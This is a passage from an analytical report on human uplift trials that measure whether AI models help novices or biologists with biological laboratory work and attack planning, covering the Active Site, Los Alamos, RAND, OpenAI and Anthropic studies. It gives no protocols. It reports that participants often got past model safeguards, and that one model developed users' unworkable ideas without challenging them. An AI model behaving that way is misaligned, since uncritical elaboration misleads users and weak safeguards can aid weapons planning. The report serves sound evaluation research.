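Only nine people finished, and the main outcome counts the other 144 as identical failures, although some nearly finished and others barely started. Recording how far each person got is one way to recover this information. Active Site had registered an intermediate milestone for each task. In three of the four tasks after micropipetting, a larger share of the AI group reached the milestone: 75% against 65% in cell culture, 29% against 24% in cloning, and 18% against 9% in RNA quantification. In virus production, both groups were at 13%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

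Hong and colleagues then divided those four tasks into 22 smaller steps, a breakdown that was not among their registered outcomes. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each of the steps except the last step of cloning. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the furthest step each person reached and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further.

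The AI group's lead in 21 of 22 comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones. If the 22 comparisons were independent and the models had no effect, the AI group would lead in 21 or more of them about once in 180,000 trials. If the results for all the steps in a task rose and fell together, there would in effect be only four comparisons, one per task, and the AI group would lead in all four by luck once in 16 trials. The true strength of the evidence is between these two cases, probably closer to the second.

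The choice of steps matters too. The first step of every task is that the participant reported starting it. For virus production, the list uses a lower intermediate standard than the registered milestone, on which the groups were level. Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps in its own summary, which shows how much the total depends on how the steps are defined. Some of the scoring was also generous. The trial counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for cloning, but Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked participants' notebooks and found that only 33 of them used the right materials in their last attempt.

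The other way to recover information is to pool the tasks, which Hong and colleagues did after seeing how few people had finished. Their model includes a skill level for each participant, and a difficulty and an effect of AI access for each task. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so an estimate based on few successes, such as the one for virus production, moves towards the average for all the tasks. Pooling makes the estimates steadier, because the many successes in micropipetting and cell culture help to estimate the effect on tasks where few people succeeded. It is sensible when the tasks have a lot in common.

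The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI access helps at all. The main analysis's interval for completing all three tasks in the core sequence has the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence.

For the core sequence, the pooled model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate changed direction because the model also draws on the other tasks, where the AI group did better. Its credibility depends on how well help with cell culture predicts help with cloning, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Hong and colleagues report that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got wrong answers when they asked the models about cloning. If most people fail at cloning, better help with the other tasks will not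 much increase the number who finish.

Ratios for single tasks are also hard to convert into a ratio for a whole project. If the gains were independent, a 1.42-fold gain on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.9 overall. But the same few people tended to succeed at everything, and a model adds few complete successes if it mostly helps people who would have failed at another stage anyway.

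These results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little with laboratory work. The clearest evidence for this comes from analyses that Hong and colleagues designed after the trial. These analyses measure progress towards a finished virus more than success in making one. A new trial that registered the steps and the pooled model in advance would be much more convincing, even if it were no larger.

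### What the trial left out

The trial did not test whether models help people acquire materials or set up a laboratory, because participants worked in a fully equipped one that stocked the materials they needed. Models might be especially helpful with these stages, since finding suppliers and choosing equipment is mostly desk work, or they might be of little use against suppliers' checks on customers.

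Participants also never had to join the steps together. Active Site deliberately used unrelated materials in different tasks, partly for safety, and supplied ready-made materials for virus production, so someone whose cloning had failed could still attempt that task. Participants got a separate result for each task, whereas in a real project a mistake at one stage can ruin the next without any obvious sign of what went wrong. Active Site had also made the cloning simpler than it usually is.

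These omissions made the participants' work easier than an attacker's, but other conditions made it harder. The imagined attacker in Karnofsky's threshold has six months, and could study in the evenings or ask questions on a forum. Participants had 156 hours and could do neither. The 5.2% is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on what a novice could achieve with these models.

The trial also measured what ordinary users got from the models, which may be less than the models could provide. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can convey a problem that a novice would not know how to describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

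Hong and colleagues found no evidence that heavier users did better at cell culture. But that comparison is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, and because usage was not randomised, it may be skewed by struggling participants asking for more help. They say the trial may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. Someone with more practice at using AI models, or with software that connects a model to specialised biology tools, might get considerably further.

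Another omission is that novices might not do the laboratory work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a novice could use a model to design an experiment and then hand it to trained staff or to a cloud laboratory, a commercial facility where automated equipment runs experiments for remote customers. The novice would then need no manual skill, so the low success rates in the Active Site trial would offer little reassurance. The main barrier would be the chance that the people running the facility noticed what they were being asked to make. A trial could test this with harmless designs, some chosen to look suspicious, but it would test the facility as much as the model.

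### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. The work took three days, and each person had two attempts.

Three of the five people with the model got through all three days at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four with the model and three without it had succeeded. With groups this small, the difference would have to be at least four people to be statistically significant by the one-sided test that Active Site used. Romero-Severson and colleagues claim only that their result is consistent with uplift, not that it is significant.

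A final chemical test found that one person in each group who had apparently completed every stage had produced no detectable protein. Without this objective measurement, both would have been counted as successes. The confirmed successes were three with the model and two without it.

The control group did too well for the task to show much uplift. It also had help, because an expert gave some assistance to anyone in either group who got stuck, so that everybody would complete as much of the work as possible. This was reasonable in a pilot meant to find out where people struggle, but it makes the success rates almost useless as a measure of uplift, since the control group got some of the expert advice that the model was supposed to replace. The Active Site team avoided this problem by giving no technical help and accepting that most people would fail.

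The pilot's observations are more useful. In preliminary work with a version of ChatGPT that handled speech and video, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers found the speech and video distracting and mostly used text instead. The o1 model seemed to avoid the red-button mistake, but some participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. Neither problem would show up in a question set scored on the model's written answers.

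Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should abandon formal hypothesis testing. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that trials should instead record in detail how people use a model and where they go wrong. They add that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such a trial.

The case for detailed records is good, and the Active Site trial kept them too, but the rest of the argument goes too far. Variation between people is a reason to randomise and recruit more participants, and Active Site showed that a trial with 153 is feasible. Developers with capability thresholds eventually have to judge whether a model has crossed them, because they must decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Watching ten people can show how a model helps or misleads a novice, but judging whether it has crossed a threshold also requires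 some idea of how often novices succeed.

### Other laboratory trials

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run its own laboratory studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's conclusion from December 2025 that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" ("wet lab" means physical laboratory work). This may well be true without showing uplift, because novices may also succeed without a model. In the Active Site trial, four people succeeded with a model and five succeeded without one. The institute also reports that models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, but this result is about planning rather than laboratory work. Hong and colleagues count the institute's work among earlier laboratory studies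 that were short or had ten or fewer participants.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, or a laboratory trial of uplift in people who already have scientific training. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as a future step. They think such trials might find more uplift, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the participants' transcripts. The Active Site result applies to models from mid-2025 and is not evidence that current models give novices little help.

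Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial and suggests extending the method to PhD students and chemical synthesis. If better models push the success rate well above 6%, the same number of participants will be enough to detect the change. In case they don't, the organisers could preregister a step-by-step outcome, which would provide more data from participants who fail. They would need a new control group either way, because novices' unaided success could change with different recruits or better online videos.

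Funding for laboratory trials may become easier to find. In autumn 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's two objectives is to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, and regular trials would be an obvious way to check whether it does.

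## Human advisers and trial transcripts as a basis for quicker tests

The low success rates in the Active Site trial could mean that the models gave good advice that novices lacked the manual skill to follow, or that much of the advice was bad. A trial with human advisers can help distinguish these explanations because it shows how far novices get with good advice. Karnofsky proposed the design mainly as a source of ideas for quicker tests, but it may be at least as useful for checking the assumptions behind those tests.

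### How the design works

The expert in Karnofsky's design plays a future AI model over a messaging service, so they can read questions, look at photographs and reply, but they can't demonstrate anything at the bench.

The organisers have to decide whether the expert may contact participants first or only answer their questions. An expert who checks in after two days of silence, as a good teacher would, shows what remote advice can do at its best. Most chatbots wait for a question, so an expert who only replies is closer to the models people use now.

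The design needs a lot of expert time. Suppose 75 novices each want ten minutes of advice in every session of a trial as long as Active Site's, which had 39 four-hour sessions. That comes to 12.5 hours of advice per session, or about 490 hours over the whole trial, and at least four experts have to be on duty at once. With so few experts, the result also depends on who they are. If one of the four is a much better teacher than the others, the 19 or so novices who share that expert will all tend to do better, and the trial will have less statistical power than it would if the 75 novices' results were independent.

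Karnofsky wrote in September 2024 that some trials of this kind were under way, but that their details could not be shared. He gave no results, so the success rates in the next two subsections are invented.

### What expert advice is worth

Suppose 6% of the control group complete a proxy task, compared with 30% of the novices advised by an expert. Expert advice then raises the completion rate by about 24 percentage points, and a model that only matches the expert can raise it by about as much.

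Karnofsky's December 2024 paper describes the capability threshold as a model that can advise a novice "as effectively as a human expert", giving that person a substantial chance of success. Whether a model that matches the expert also gives novices a substantial chance depends on how often they succeed with the expert's help. It would if they succeed 30% of the time, but not if they succeed 4% of the time, which is well below the 10% that Karnofsky suggests as a substantial chance.

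If the two groups succeed equally often, that casts doubt on the worry about remote advice, at least for that task. Karnofsky mentions this check only as a side benefit, though most of the other tests depend on its result.

A trial would need more participants to give a reassuring result than an alarming one. Detecting a rise from 6% to 30% takes about 40 people per group, by the formula the Active Site team used. But if a trial with 75 people per group found a success rate of 6% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend nearly 8 points either way, so the advice might still have doubled the success rate.

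Equal success rates could also mean that nobody had enough time, since an expert can save a novice from wasted attempts but can't make cells grow faster. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the compressed timetable as one likely reason for the low success rates in both groups.

A model could also add more than the 24 points. It is available at any hour and can move from virology to a broken piece of equipment to a data file within a few minutes, whereas a human expert needs sleep and usually knows only one or two fields well. Novices may also ask a model things they would be embarrassed to ask a professor. The organisers could reduce the gap by hiring experts from different fields to work in shifts, but this would make an already expensive design more expensive.

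A model can score higher than experts on an exam without being as good an adviser. The Active Site novices had o3, which had outscored most virologists on such an exam, but they still did no better on the core sequence. In a conversation, an expert can notice that the novice has misunderstood, ask for a clearer photograph or admit to not knowing. To match an expert adviser, a model has to help as much in the same conversations.

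For these reasons, human advisers may be best used in an ordinary laboratory trial, where they would help a third group alongside one with a model and one with only the internet. If the Active Site trial had included such a group and 30% of its members had completed the core sequence, the models' advice would have been the obvious explanation for the model group's low completion rate. If about 6% had completed it, better models would probably not have changed the result much within eight weeks.

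### Finding the hardest steps

The trial can also show where in the task advice makes a difference. The table below uses invented figures and splits the same task into three stages. Each percentage is the pass rate among people who reached that stage.

| Stage | Control group | Group with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 80% | 85% |
| Choosing a method | 25% | 88% |
| Carrying it out by hand | 30% | 40% |
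| Whole task | 6% | 30% |

Two of the stages are hard for the control group, but the expert makes a large difference only to the choice of method. A quick test for models should concentrate on that choice, because a model that does badly there can't provide most of what the expert provided. Questions about carrying out the method would be much less informative. Most people fail to carry it out even with an expert's help, so a model could answer those questions perfectly and still help very few people.

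Success rates for later stages can be misleading. Three quarters of the control group's members who reach the second stage drop out there, and those who remain are probably more able than average, which makes the expert look less useful at the third stage than they are. Giving everyone ready-made materials at the start of each stage would avoid this but would make the task less like a real project.

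Counting messages is a poor substitute for recording success at each stage, because people ask about what they know they don't understand. A novice who doesn't notice a mistake won't ask about it.

### Whether practical skill can be taught remotely

Sociologists of science have given some reasons to doubt that advice from a distance is enough. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of them had managed it from written sources alone, even though they were staffed by professional physicists. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had built a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had not built one was not enough. A language model resembles the go-between because most of its knowledge comes from text.

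Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed weapons designers and concluded that much of a designer's judgement comes from practice and from working with experienced colleagues. They argued that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if everyone stopped designing them for long enough. The Nth Country Experiment is some evidence against this, though it tested only whether people could design a weapon on paper.

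Both studies mostly compare documents with personal contact. An expert who answers questions and looks at photographs by chat falls between the two, and neither study shows how much of the benefit of personal contact would remain in that format. Video further narrows the gap between documents and personal contact, which may be why both groups in the Active Site trial found YouTube so helpful.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio in October 2026 by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and others, argues that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It separates expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and knowledge that resides in a team's shared practices. A remote adviser should be best at passing on expert judgement, because the adviser only has to put it into words when asked. Muscle memory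 still takes practice, whoever gives the advice.

They also estimate how long different skills take to learn:

- Manual techniques such as pipetting take days with supervision and weeks without it.
- Following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures each take weeks to months.
- Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented takes years.

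They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so a would-be attacker's inexperience is weak protection. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM biological engineering competition each year.

That evidence shows that the skills are common, but most of those students presumably had a teacher in the room. The Active Site results partly support Jia and colleagues. Few people got stuck on basic manual technique, but most failed at cloning. Learning the separate techniques was evidently not enough for most people to complete a harder task.

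Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that a laboratory trial of uplift also tests whether a model can reproduce tacit knowledge. A group with human advisers would make such a test easier to interpret, because a model's failure to teach a skill is weak evidence about the model's ability if no remote teacher could have taught it.

### Where the Active Site participants went wrong

The Active Site transcripts provide some direct evidence on whether poor advice or lack of manual skill held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, a US research organisation, reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's records and analysed their conversations with the models. They first looked at whether participants chose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them, a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill. They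 expected models to be good at this, and participants' choices were fairly easy to check.

Many of the 56 people whom the trial had counted as requesting the right materials had also requested wrong ones, and then used those. The notebook records of participants' last attempts divide the AI group as follows:

| Outcome in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
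| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right materials and method but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%), which makes lab work look like the main obstacle. On the new count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 41% of them succeeded. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

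By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate would have been 32%, compared with the control group's 18%, and the difference would have been statistically significant by the trial's one-sided test. This estimate is generous, because people who choose well are probably also more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway.

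They report that the models "frequently gave incorrect advice". The 27 people who used the wrong materials don't measure how frequently, because some may have ignored good advice or never asked for any. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Measuring how often this happened is laborious, and METR treats finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation as an unsolved problem. Researchers could use a newer model for the first reading, but it might accept the older models' mistakes as correct.

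Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The counts support this, since 31 people made a wrong choice that a good adviser could have corrected remotely. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so the counts don't show that manual skill was unimportant. The researchers also chose this part of the task partly because they expected models to be useful there, and other parts may depend more on manual skill. Their analysis is also not independent of the argument that tacit knowledge is overrated, because SecureBio published both pieces, nine days apart, and Nelly Mak is an author of both.

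The mid-2025 models were also much worse than 2026 models at handling poorly written questions. Novices write many such questions, so a test with only clearly written questions would have missed this weakness.

### From a conversation to a test question

The questions that participants ask their adviser can become test questions for a model. Karnofsky gives the example of showing the model a photograph of unfinished work and asking it to diagnose a fault.

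Baking bread is a harmless example. A beginner sends an experienced baker a photograph of a flat, heavy loaf and says they followed the recipe. The baker asks how warm the kitchen was and how long the dough rose. The beginner answers that it was 16°C and that the dough rose for an hour, as the recipe said. The baker explains that dough rises slowly in the cold and suggests waiting until it has doubled in size.

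A test writer could turn this into a single question: a beginner left dough to rise for an hour at 16°C and baked the loaf in the photograph, so what probably went wrong, and what should they do next time? The marking guide might be:

- One point for saying that the dough had not risen for long enough.
- One point for blaming the cold kitchen.
- One point for telling the beginner to go by the size of the dough and not the clock.
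- One point for suggesting a way to check that the yeast is alive, since dead yeast would also produce a flat loaf.
- No points at all if the answer includes advice that would ruin the next loaf, such as leaving the dough to rise in a hot oven.

The last rule is strict because a beginner can't tell which parts of a mostly correct answer to ignore. The transcript helps with writing the guide because it may record whether the next loaf rose. A question made up without a trial provides no such check on the expert's answer.

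But the finished question already contains the most important clue, the temperature, which the beginner had not thought to mention and the baker learned only by asking. A beginner who assumed that home-made bread is always heavy would not have written. The question also leaves out what happened next, such as whether the beginner understood what dough looks like when it has doubled.

These omissions mostly make the test easier for the model. Marking answers by how closely they resemble the expert's can make it harder, because a model may give a different answer that is just as good or better. Markers should reward advice that would work, even if the expert did not think of it.

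Test writers can recover some of what the question leaves out by giving the model the beginner's original message, with its vague wording and missing facts, and awarding a point for asking about the temperature. They can't replay the rest of the conversation, because the beginner's second message was a reply to the baker, and the model may have asked a different question. Another model could play the beginner and reveal the temperature only when asked. That would test follow-up questions inexpensively, but a simulated beginner might describe the dough more accurately, or follow instructions more faithfully, than a real one.

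Karnofsky warns that a model may do well on a test because it has memorised similar tasks. Organisers can also reduce this risk by keeping the transcripts private, since a model can't have memorised conversations that were never in its training data. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair or the marking is right.

Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* introduces BenchBench-Protocol, a question set built from records of thousands of real experiments, though not from novices' conversations. It tests whether models can troubleshoot and improve laboratory procedures as expert scientists do. Benchling sells software to laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The set shows that test writers can draw on real experiments in large numbers, but scientists' records probably contain few of the mistakes that only a beginner would make. Testing a model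 as an adviser to novices still requires collecting those mistakes from novices.

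## Trials in which people plan and answer questions without laboratory work

A desk-based trial has real users and a control group, like a laboratory trial, but involves no laboratory work. Organisers may ask participants to write a plan, such as a protocol for making a virus, or set them hard questions with known answers. Experts or software then mark the results.

Participants in these trials can work on a task much closer to the dangerous one than they could safely do in a laboratory, because they can write a protocol for a virus that no organiser would let them grow. The finished plan may itself be dangerous, so organisers have to limit who reads it. Most of these trials take a few days of each participant's time, compared with eight weeks in the Active Site trial. But nobody carries out the plan, so organisers have to rely on an expert's judgement instead of an experimental result.

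### Marking a plan

Experts usually mark a plan against a scoring guide, or rubric, which awards points for each element a good plan needs. Anthropic used a 96-point rubric in a trial it reported in April 2026, in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) The rubric also included 18 checks for critical failures, errors that would each make the whole procedure fail.

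A plan with a critical failure cannot work, however many points it earns. If one plan earns 80 of the 96 points but contains a critical failure, and another earns 55 and contains none, only the second could work. A group's average score can therefore rise a lot without anyone producing a workable plan.

A rough calculation relates the average number of critical failures to the share of workable plans. If a plan passes each of the 18 checks independently with probability p, it passes all of them with probability p¹⁸.

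| Average critical failures per plan | Chance of passing each check | Plans with no critical failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 4.3 | 76% | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 40% |

Anthropic's trials have produced averages of 5.8 and 4.3, and the lower figures in the table are hypothetical. Real errors are probably not independent, since someone who understands the procedure will tend to pass most of the checks, so flawless plans may be more common than the table suggests. Still, the share of workable plans stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A developer would get little warning if it counted only workable plans, but if it looked only at average scores it might become alarmed by plans that would all fail.

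A critical failure is also less final outside a trial, because an attacker whose first attempt failed could ask the model what went wrong, while trial participants submit their plan only once. But Anthropic points out that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out, so an attacker with a flawless plan might still fail.

Markers should not know which participants had a model, but a model's help can show in the writing. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with a model's help were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. An expert who notices this can guess which group wrote a plan, and may mistake length for quality. Having markers check for specific content reduces the problem.

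### The trials of January 2024

RAND published one of the first desk-based trials in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In the trial, 36 people with different levels of expertise planned a biological attack. Some had one of two AI models, and others had only the internet. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other than with the internet alone, and neither difference was statistically significant.

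The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the result may mean either that the models could offer little useful help or that their safeguards kept them from offering more. The trial was a fair test of what ordinary users could get from those products at the time, but it is much weaker evidence of what the models could do for someone who removed the safeguards.

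In a trial described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI avoided most of this problem by supplying a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and OpenAI rated their answers on a ten-point scale. With the model, experts gained 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, while students gained 0.25 and 0.41. None of the gains was statistically significant.

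A trial of this size could easily have missed a real effect. If 25 experts had the model and 25 did not, a gain had to be about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experts' bigger gains fit the argument that people with training benefit first, but they are weak evidence for it, because the difference between two uncertain estimates is more uncertain than either estimate.

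Vaccaro and colleagues object to treating results like these as reassurance. They want researchers who find no significant effect to run an equivalence test, which means choosing in advance the largest gain that would still be harmless and then showing that the true gain is very unlikely to exceed it. If OpenAI had set this limit at one point on its scale, almost any margin of error would have extended past it, because the experts' estimated gain in accuracy was already 0.88.

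Both trials tested models that are now long out of date, so they are useful mainly as lessons in design.

### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a non-profit's comparison of seven AI developers, lists a single trial, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with the internet only or with a version of Claude without safeguards as well. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The list has no trials for the other six developers, which include Google DeepMind and OpenAI. (It evidently leaves out OpenAI's trial from 2024, perhaps because it concerns newer models.)

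Anthropic has also run trials in which PhD-level biologists must work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, compares three models on this task. The control scores in the table were calculated for this report by dividing each score by the ratio Anthropic reported.

| Model | Average score with the model | Control group's average score | Ratio | Critical failures with the model, out of 18 |
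|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important sign of growing ability: a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, but only ten people had the model and eleven did not, so the trial was too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6.

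The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group did better with the extra time. If the Opus 4.5 control group had scored 0.27, as the earlier one did, the ratio would have been about 2.4. Anthropic sensibly compares each model with the control group that had the same amount of time, but the threshold becomes harder to reach as control groups improve. No score can exceed 1, so with a control score of 0.34, even perfect protocols would give a ratio of only 2.9. If the control group averaged more than 0.5, no group using a model could double its score.

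The Mythos Preview trial used a similar task and gave participants 16 hours. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, with average scores of 0.64 and 0.37 respectively. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

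People who had used the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures by the new card's count, fewer than people who had used Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have helped people less, but the comparison is too rough to tell, because each group had ten people and the Opus 4.5 participants had an extra day. A difference of one critical failure between two models may mean very little.

An average of 4.3 critical failures would have met Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4.5, which was fewer than 4.5. By the time of the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic was using a stricter threshold of fewer than 1.8. It had warned that the earlier threshold was very cautious and might change, and there is a good argument for the change, because a protocol with four critical failures does not work. But a threshold that a developer can replace between trials is a weaker commitment than one it has to keep. If developers also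 reported each new result against the old threshold, readers could at least see when a model had met it.

In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists spent up to 16 hours using Mythos Preview to plan how to create a catastrophic biological agent. All ten had the model, so there was no comparison group, and the outside experts who graded the plans had to judge how much it had helped. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the experts had judged even one plan both substantially improved by the model and likely to succeed, but no plan met both criteria.

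An attacker needs only one workable plan, so looking for one makes more sense than averaging. But ten people are too few to show that workable plans are rare. Even if about a quarter of such biologists could produce one with the model's help, there would be a 5% chance that none of the ten did. Ruling out a rate of 10% at the same 5% level would take 29 participants, all of them unsuccessful.

The markers also commented that when a participant proposed an idea that could not work, Mythos Preview sometimes developed it in detail without challenging it, which the count does not capture. A model that does this helps people who can already tell good ideas from bad ones much more than people who can't.

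Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to try planning an attack with the model and rate how much it helped. The median expert thought it saved meaningful time. Several said it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one of them warned that people may not notice its mistakes outside their own field. Experts' impressions are therefore a poor replacement for a control group.

### Novices and hard biology questions

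Zhang and colleagues tested novices on a much wider range of tasks, grouped into eight sets. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered 206 questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI models, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without them. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the longer computer tasks in the other two sets. Most of them did one task, either with the models or without.

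Participants who had the models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. Their overall accuracy was a little over 17%, compared with about 5% without the models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5.1% without models to 27.7% with them. That test gives credit for a question only if the participant picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so a score of 5% may understate what people know. When the researchers counted partial successes, people with models still came closer to the right answer.

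This is much stronger evidence of uplift than the trials of 2024 produced, though it rests largely on ten people. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but it doesn't show how well the ten represent other novices. Each person answered dozens of questions, so one with a talent for using AI could noticeably raise the average.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a novice with a model is better than an expert given the same time. The time difference matters less for judging the danger, since an attacker can usually spare an extra hour.

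The exception was the 13-hour task, in which 15 people worked through the design of a biological agent in six parts. The control group averaged 58.2% and the group with models averaged 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models made no difference because everyone had received the scientific paper the task was based on. Participants had two hours to study it and did not have to find the method themselves.

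If that is right, the models may help on other tasks partly by finding the right source. The explanation is plausible but untested, and running the task again without the paper would test it directly. Other possible explanations are that the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, that some models refused to help, and that even a large effect could go undetected in a comparison of 15 people. The task most like planning a real project is the only one of the eight sets on which the models did not help.

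Participants were also overconfident. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were correct about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without models. This would be a serious weakness in a long project, where someone acts on one answer before asking the next question, but a test that marks each answer separately does not capture it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards did little to stop participants, because in about 90% of cases participants gave no sign of trouble getting past them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since someone who mentions no trouble may never have met a refusal. An AI model coded the participants' comments, and it recorded refusals by AI models for 25% of the people who had models and 22% of the control group, who were not supposed to use any. The coding is therefore unlikely to have measured refusals well.

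### When the model does better alone

On most of the sets, people who had the models did worse than the best model did by itself. On a test of molecular biology, for example, they scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. To measure whether people add anything, Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing the score of people working with a model by the score of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. A result above 1 means that the combination did better than either did alone. For the molecular biology test, the result is 25.3 ÷ 49.2, or about 0.5.

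Zhang and colleagues did find one such case, a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam. People with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some participants had found the answers to a few questions online, which may explain part of the advantage. The researchers stopped collecting data on that set early to limit the problem.

Novices seem to have done poorly elsewhere partly because they trusted the models too little. Most tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to do better. Deferring makes sense on questions where the model is usually right and the novice is usually wrong, but it would be a mistake with a model like Mythos Preview that elaborates on users' bad ideas.

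When a task ends in a written answer, the model's score on its own is a good guide to the help it can offer, because anyone can copy its answer. If people using the model score lower than the model alone, their result shows how well they used it rather than the most it could have given them. A cautious estimate therefore uses the higher of the two scores.

In the Mythos Preview trial, the biologists added little to the protocols. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own, using software that gave it additional tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the protocols written by biologists who used the model. If that pattern holds, developers can learn much of what they would from a planning trial by marking the model's own plans, which requires markers but no participants. They would still need participants to find out how the model responds to users'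 mistaken ideas.

### Changing models, leaky control groups and unequal skill

Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 practitioners in the summer of 2025. The interviews covered 16 trials, with a median of 110 participants. The difficulties the practitioners describe affect laboratory trials as well as desk-based ones. The researchers approached several times as many people as they interviewed, but only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may miss problems specific to developers' own trials.

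A model can change during a trial. An interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name and version had stayed the same. If such a change affects all participants at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result reflects a mixture of two models. If participants start at different times, some of them are effectively in a different experiment because they use a different model.

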